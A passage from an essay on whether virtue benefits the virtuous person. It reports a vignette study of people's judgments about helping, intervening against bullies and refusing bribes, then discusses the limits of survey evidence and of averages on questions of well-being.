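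Zhou then described situations with either a little or a lot at stake. In one, helping a boy pick up his dropped stationery meant either waiting 15 minutes for another bus or missing the trials for a soccer team. In another, protecting a boy from bullies meant either missing a bus or risking injury. In a third, a headteacher could accept either a fancy dinner or a large sum of money for giving a fellowship to an unqualified student.

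| Share of participants who agreed | A little at stake | A lot at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Helping the boy is good for the helper | 51% | 16% |
| Stopping the bullies is good for the person who does it | 75% | 31% |
| Taking the bribe is good for the headteacher | 16% | 58% |

When participants thought helping would be good for the helper, they nearly always said he should do it (88 times out of 96). When they thought it would not be, they said so only about a quarter of the time. But almost everyone said the headteacher should refuse the bribe, including those who thought taking it would be good for him. They treated honesty as Prichard did, as something a person owes whether or not it benefits him, but treated helping as optional when it would not be good for the helper.

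The sample was small, and what people think about a story may not be what they would do. Their opinions are also weak evidence about whether virtue makes people better off. They may be drawing on experience, but they can be wrong. In Eriksson's research, people expected selfish people to earn more, but selfish people earned less. Opinions about who is happy are also hard to interpret, because experiments reported in *True Happiness* suggest that moral value is part of what people ordinarily mean by happiness. Someone who says that a cruel man cannot be truly happy may be condemning him rather than predicting how he feels.

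### The people averages leave out

Even if virtue made most people happier, it could still make some people much less happy. Suppose honest people are usually 0.3 points happier than others on a ten-point scale, but one honest person in 100 faces a duty that lowers her happiness by 5 points. Honest people are still 0.25 points happier on average, and a survey would correctly show that they are better off as a group. But if the person facing that duty could foresee her loss, the average would give her no self-interested reason to do it. As with Hursthouse's bet, the average is most useful to someone who does not yet know which duties she will face.

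Surveys also rarely cover the extreme cases that philosophers argue about most, so psychologists know least about them. People who gave up their lives, such as Sidgwick's soldier who stayed at his post and the farm boy who refused to join the SS, cannot be surveyed. Studies of students and employees include few people who went to prison for their beliefs or lost their careers for exposing a fraud. They also include few dictators, and a man who has hidden a crime for 30 years has no reason to mention it.

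Larger and longer studies could fill some of these gaps, but they could not settle what makes a life good. If a fraudulent broker and an honest one both truthfully rate their happiness at 8 out of 10, people who disagree about whether honesty is part of living well will still disagree about whether the honest broker is better off.
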